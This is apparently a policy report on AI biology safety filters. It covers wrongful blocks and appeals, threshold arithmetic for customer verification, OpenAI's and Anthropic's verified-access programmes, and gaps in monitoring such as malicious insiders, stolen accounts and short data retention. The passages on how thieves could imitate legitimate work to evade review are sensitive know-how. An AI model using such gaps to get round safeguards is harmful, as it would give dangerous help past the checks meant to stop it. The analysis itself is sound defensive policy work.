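Appealing is often more trouble than it is worth. OpenAI asks users who report repeated blocks for the exact message, the model, the date, time and time zone, a description of the task and, where available, a request number. Few people will gather all that when they can ask another model the same question in seconds.

Some users send their complaints to a company other than the one blocking them. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a customer of the coding tool Cursor reported Anthropic's blocks to Cursor. Cursor's staff replied that they were seeing many false positives on legitimate code, but that the error came from Anthropic, and suggested switching models. Unless Cursor passes such reports on, Anthropic won't count them.

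The companies' instructions also affect what people report. On its page for Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic invites reports of blocks that seem unrelated to its restricted subjects or that repeatedly affect legitimate security work, but it doesn't mention legitimate biology. Its equivalent page for Fable 5, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, invites reports from people doing legitimate work in any restricted area. A virologist who followed both pages literally would report a block on Fable 5 but not the same block on Opus 5.5.

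Even a perfectly run appeals process can leave legitimate research blocked if company policy deliberately restricts the subject. Reviewers who check only whether the filter followed the policy will reject an appeal from a vaccine researcher who works on a restricted subject.

Anthropic's ban figures show how uncertain the number of false positives can be. In the first half of 2026, users appealed only about 3.5% of account bans. If Anthropic judged every appeal correctly and all the other bans were justified, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably much too high, since people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, but the appeals data alone can't narrow the range.

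Developers could get better counts of false positives from logs than from complaints, because logs include the blocks that nobody reported. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises them to log blocked requests and look for patterns in the false positives.

Changes in the number of complaints can mislead too. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 requests a week and users report 2% of them, which produces 20 reports. If the company halves the false positives but makes its feedback button easier to find, so that users report 4%, it will still receive 20 reports.

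## Customer verification as an alternative to blocking content

Customer verification means that a provider checks who is asking and why, then uses that information to decide whether to grant access. It is meant to lower the base rate of misuse among approved users, so the provider can set a higher threshold for blocking their requests.

### How verification changes the threshold

In the earlier example, a provider received a million biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and treated a miss as 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block. The expected-cost rule then gave a required likelihood ratio of about 1. Now suppose that only one request in 10 million from verified users is harmful. With the same costs, the rule gives:

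required likelihood ratio = (1 / 100,000) × 10,000,000 = 100

With the more accurate screen from that example, the provider would wrongly block about 680 of every million requests from verified users instead of 17,400, but it would catch about 85% of harmful requests instead of 98%. A million verified requests contain only 0.1 harmful ones on average, so the extra misses are as bad as about 1,400 wrong blocks, while the provider avoids more than 16,000 wrong blocks.

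The assumed hundredfold drop in the base rate depends on how well the check separates misusers from researchers. If people who pass the check send half of all legitimate requests, they must send no more than 0.5% of the harmful ones to achieve that drop. If they send 20% of the legitimate requests and 1% of the harmful ones, the base rate falls only 20-fold. A strict entry rule doesn't make the verified group safer if it turns away researchers and misusers in equal proportion, because the base rate stays the same.

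Verification also changes the best threshold for unverified users. In the next table, we assume that half of the million requests come from verified users and that nearly all the harmful ones come from unverified users.

| Group | Requests | Harmful requests | Required likelihood ratio | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 17,400 (1.7%) |
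| Verified users | 500,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 340 (0.07%) |
| Unverified users | 500,000 | 9.95 | 0.5 | 12,900 (2.6%) |

Wrong blocks fall by about a quarter overall, but their rate among unverified users rises by about half. A provider could leave the public threshold unchanged, but it would then miss slightly more harmful requests than it would at the threshold set by the rule.

A miss may also do more harm when the user is verified, because a trained scientist with a laboratory is better placed to act on a harmful answer. If that makes a miss ten times as bad, the required likelihood ratio for verified users falls from 100 to 10, and the screen wrongly blocks about 0.4% of their requests. But an expert may need the model's help less, and a wrong block harms a professional more than a casual user. Both would raise the ratio again.

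### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI's special access programme, begun in 2025, is for select institutions that already have a service agreement. An institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety controls, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and other acute risks, and still monitors for abuse.

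A second programme covers OpenAI's general-purpose models. Applicants use the form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to state a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The organisation may use the models only for the activities in its approved application, such as vaccine development, public health work or supervised teaching.

On the form, the organisation also has to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against malicious insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can ask for documents at any time, but it relies heavily on what applicants say about themselves. It can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund.

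The third programme offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April for business customers in the United States, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. On 11 September, OpenAI opened it to organisations worldwide that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users.

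OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page, sets out the process:

1. Someone with authority to represent the organisation signs in and completes an identity check for it.
2. The applicant describes the research and the intended use.
3. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which of two tiers the organisation qualifies for.
4. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and prices, and authorises activation.
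5. The organisation gives approved staff permission to use the model.

The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The higher tier, Research, is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has released to a limited set of organisations. Moving up to Research requires another review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, which is consistent with the threshold rule if the extra review selects a lower-risk group.

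University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate academic plan. The head of the laboratory submits the application, and approval doesn't extend to the rest of the university. The plan also excludes API access, so these laboratories can't build the model into their own software.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its programme with the US government. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our support for scientists* that the first participants had enrolled. When Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add more American and foreign ones. By November, life scientists could apply for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

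For verified life scientists who use Mythos, Anthropic replaces Fable's general biology restrictions with ones designed for professional research and keeps all its other safeguards. Anthropic says the programme also covers its Opus and Sonnet models.

Access to these weaker models may provide much of the benefit. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If the gap is similarly small on other biology tasks, a company could give verified researchers most of what they need without giving them its most capable model. On a broader test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored only 0.7 percentage points more than Fable 5.2, but an average across subjects is weak evidence of what biologists lose.

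By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This lets it look for suspicious patterns across many requests without delaying each answer, but it can't undo the help an answer has already given. In a year-long project, a reviewer who becomes suspicious in June can't reread what the user asked in March unless Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer.

Verified users can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Mythos 5 became unavailable when the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations only after the government approved. A laboratory that builds its work around such a model risks losing access through a government decision as well as through a mistaken suspension.

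### What checks on DNA customers suggest about cost

DNA companies usually check a customer's legitimacy after flagging an order, so they can ask why the customer needs that particular sequence. An AI company that verifies a laboratory has a harder decision, because it is approving months of future requests before seeing them.

The AI company has an advantage because one check covers all of those requests. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 biology requests a year. At the error rates in the worked example, the screen would wrongly block about 17 of them without verification and fewer than one with it. The table shows the cost per avoided block at two of the earlier prices for a DNA customer check, and at ten times the higher price to allow for a more thorough check.

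| Cost of one check | Per avoided block, 1,000 requests a year | Per avoided block, 20 requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| $14.04 (timed test by Acelas and colleagues) | $0.84 | $42 |
| £73 (UK estimate) | £4.40 | £220 |
| £730 (ten times the UK estimate) | £44 | £2,200 |

An expensive check is probably worthwhile for a heavy user, but it usually isn't for someone who asks a biology question every few weeks. A more precise filter or a quick appeal would help that person more, so verification can't replace improvements to the public filter. These figures leave out the applicant's time, which could exceed the provider's if the organisation has to write new security policies to qualify.

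Document checks can also fail. In 1995 a culture collection shipped plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris, who was trained in microbiology but used a forged letterhead. A search of public records can confirm that a scientist exists and works on a relevant subject, but not that the person placing the order is that scientist. A DNA company can at least send the order to the institution's known address, but an AI company ships nothing, so it has to control who can log in.

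### Insiders with genuine credentials

Some people who pass every check may still intend harm. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested that conclusion. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker was the kind of person a verification programme would approve.

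The people in Anthropic's September misuse report were also scientists, as news coverage such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* emphasised. The scientists' intentions remain unclear, but the cases make it hard to treat a scientific career as proof of a harmless purpose.

Defenders of verification can reply that blocking content doesn't stop such a person either. Someone who already has the training, the laboratory and the pathogen may gain little from an AI model, so the harm from exempting them is limited to whatever the model adds. OpenAI also still refuses the most dangerous requests from verified users, in line with *BioTIER*'s recommendation that almost nobody should receive that material. A verified insider therefore gains access only to less dangerous dual-use material.

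That reply is weaker for models that can outperform experts, because even a specialist might then learn something important. Verification is safest when the provider raises its threshold for verified users and leaves the filter running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no such filter for a group of its own contractors for 11 months. If one in 10 million of those chats had been harmful, the total would have been about 13. At the worked example's general base rate of one in 100,000, it would have been about 1,330. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what the contractors did, but they show how much even a small risk matters when an exemption covers enough traffic.

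OpenAI requires customers to watch for insider threats, which helps when an honest institution has one malicious employee. It does little if the institution itself is running a weapons programme, since its managers won't report their own project under the 24-hour reporting rule. A government may have intelligence about such institutions that a company lacks, which is a good reason to involve the government in vetting.

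Monitoring also requires expertise. OpenAI observed in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that most expert red-teamers, who attack a model to test its safeguards, don't know enough about biological risks to judge whether an answer is harmful, so it pairs them with biologists. Reviewers who monitor verified laboratories probably need similar help, because they have to judge the most technical requests.

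### Researchers left outside

People at large institutions in rich countries can enter the programmes most easily. GPT-Rosalind has been open to organisations worldwide since September, but university laboratories outside the United States can't use the academic plan and need a business agreement. The Taiwanese virologist whose university couldn't afford an institutional account would still not have access. An independent scientist has no institution that could apply.

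Even a scientist with a university post may depend on someone more senior for access. Anthropic's free and discounted team plan for scientists, which is separate from the verification programme, opened with 10,000 places. A principal investigator (the head of a research group) or someone of equivalent rank must register, and can then add others in the laboratory. Biologists and chemists who joined could still use only Opus models for their research. Anthropic had checked that they were scientists, but didn't consider that enough to unlock its strongest model.

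An applicant's nationality or residence can also matter more than their research. The rules for Anthropic's research credits, which are again separate from verification, exclude legal residents of China, Iran, Russia, Sudan and several other countries or territories. Some of these exclusions reflect sanctions and export law, so the company may have little choice. But they would apply to a resident of Sudan whether that person was an epidemiologist or a weapons scientist.

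Verification can give some researchers more access without taking any from others, who can still use weaker models, but only if the provider keeps the public filter as it was. As the worked example shows, moving low-risk users into a separate group strengthens the case for treating the remaining users more strictly. A provider may also feel less pressure to improve the public filter once its largest customers stop complaining about it.

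Companies could reduce the inequality by accepting other evidence of good faith. A university biosafety officer could vouch for a student, or an established laboratory could sponsor an independent collaborator. OpenAI already includes "institutionally supervised scientific education" among its approved uses, so a university can give students access through its own account. Companies could offer people without a sponsor a tier with modest extra access and closer monitoring, which would carry less risk than full access. OpenAI's Discovery tier applies that principle, but only to organisations.

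### Stolen and shared accounts

A verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Suppose 10,000 verified users each send 1,000 requests. In the worked example, one of those 10 million requests is harmful. If a thief takes over one account and sends 100 harmful requests, the base rate rises to about one in 100,000. This matches the rate among the general public, so the theft would cancel the entire statistical advantage of verification.

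OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials or to offer GPT-Rosalind to outsiders through their own products. An organisation has to grant access user by user, and the recommended default in large workspaces is to leave the model off. These measures make casual sharing less likely, but they don't stop someone from using a stolen password or a researcher from running a friend's request.

Monitoring works better against an account thief than against an insider, because the thief's requests are likely to differ from the account holder's usual work. In the example, all 100 harmful requests come from one account, so a reviewer who compares that account's activity with the project OpenAI approved is much more likely to notice them than one who examines random requests. A patient thief could imitate the real user's work, but would then get less harmful help per day.

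### Exposure of unpublished work

Monitoring requires a person or system to examine research that may be secret. A drug company could lose a patent on a molecule if details leaked before it filed, and an academic group could lose priority for a discovery. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug but long enough for a breach to do damage.

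Anthropic's answer is the customer-controlled storage described earlier, which it developed with more than 100 business customers. In November it had not yet released this option for Mythos 5.2. Until it does, some cybersecurity customers can keep their existing agreements under which Anthropic retains no data. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

Keeping the data with the customer solves much of the privacy problem but creates a conflict of interest. The customer's reviewers may understand the science better than Anthropic's, but they may hesitate to report a colleague, and a dishonest institution would be reviewing itself. One compromise would be to let customers handle routine flags and send the few most serious ones to an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality.

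Academic users may have weaker data protection than companies. According to OpenAI, approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself turn on zero data retention, and enterprise customers' security and privacy arrangements don't automatically apply to the academic plan. A laboratory that joins to avoid wrongful blocks should check how OpenAI will handle its data before uploading unpublished results.

### Who decides who counts as a scientist

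Verification shifts the judgement from content to people, but the company still makes it. OpenAI tells applicants who question a decision to follow the instructions in their decision notice or contact support, and doesn't describe an independent appeal. A laboratory may never learn whether it was rejected because of its research, country, security policies or small budget.

An AI company has some good reasons to decide for itself which customers get verified access. It knows what its model can do, and it may face lawsuits and public anger if a customer misuses the model. But it also earns more from a large drug company than from a small charity, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer access mainly through organisational accounts. Even an honest reviewer will find it easier to approve a famous company with a compliance department than an unfamiliar institute abroad.

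In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the five September cases, Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law provides equivalent safeguards. This also affects wrongly rejected researchers, because no law sets the standard a company must apply to them. Governments could set one, but their involvement could also tie access to foreign policy, as the export controls on Mythos 5 did.

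The select agent rules require a government background check, which surveyed researchers rated highly. AI companies could accept that clearance as evidence of trustworthiness, then decide separately what each model should be allowed to do. However, relatively few people hold the clearance, and most biologists who run into AI filters don't work with listed pathogens.

### Blocking, verification and monitoring compared

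| | Blocking by content | Verification | Verification with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the cost** | Everyone whose legitimate work resembles a restricted subject | Applicants, the provider that checks them, and researchers who can't qualify | The same people, plus verified users whose work reviewers may read |
| **What it misses** | Dangerous requests disguised as ordinary research | Malicious insiders, dishonest institutions and stolen accounts | Harm from answers given before anyone notices, and misuse that resembles the approved project |
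| **What evidence exists** | Benchmarks, figures from real traffic and staged attacks | Costs and times for DNA customer checks, and surveys on government background checks | Investigations of misuse by ordinary users, but no published results for verified ones |

The evidence about blocking is much better than the evidence about verification, although plenty of it indicates that blocking works badly for biologists. The case for verification rests mainly on the plausible assumption that vetted institutions send far fewer harmful requests. Monitoring makes that assumption less important because it gives the provider a chance to correct a bad approval.

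The OpenAI and Anthropic programme pages give no approval rates, waiting times or counts of misuse by verified users. A researcher can't tell whether to expect an answer in days or months, or whether institutions like theirs are usually approved. Outsiders also don't know whether any verified users have misused their access, or whether reviewers have ever detected misuse.

Providers could easily publish approval rates and waiting times, ideally by country and type of institution. The rate of harmful requests would be much harder to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 10 million, reviewers would have to check about 30 million randomly chosen requests without finding a harmful one. That would take 7.8 million hours if each check took 15.6 minutes, the time a person needed to check one DNA customer. A provider could more realistically investigate a random sample of verified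 accounts, looking at each user's whole pattern of work. If it examined 3,000 accounts and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one account in 1,000 was misusing the model, provided its reviewers could recognise misuse.
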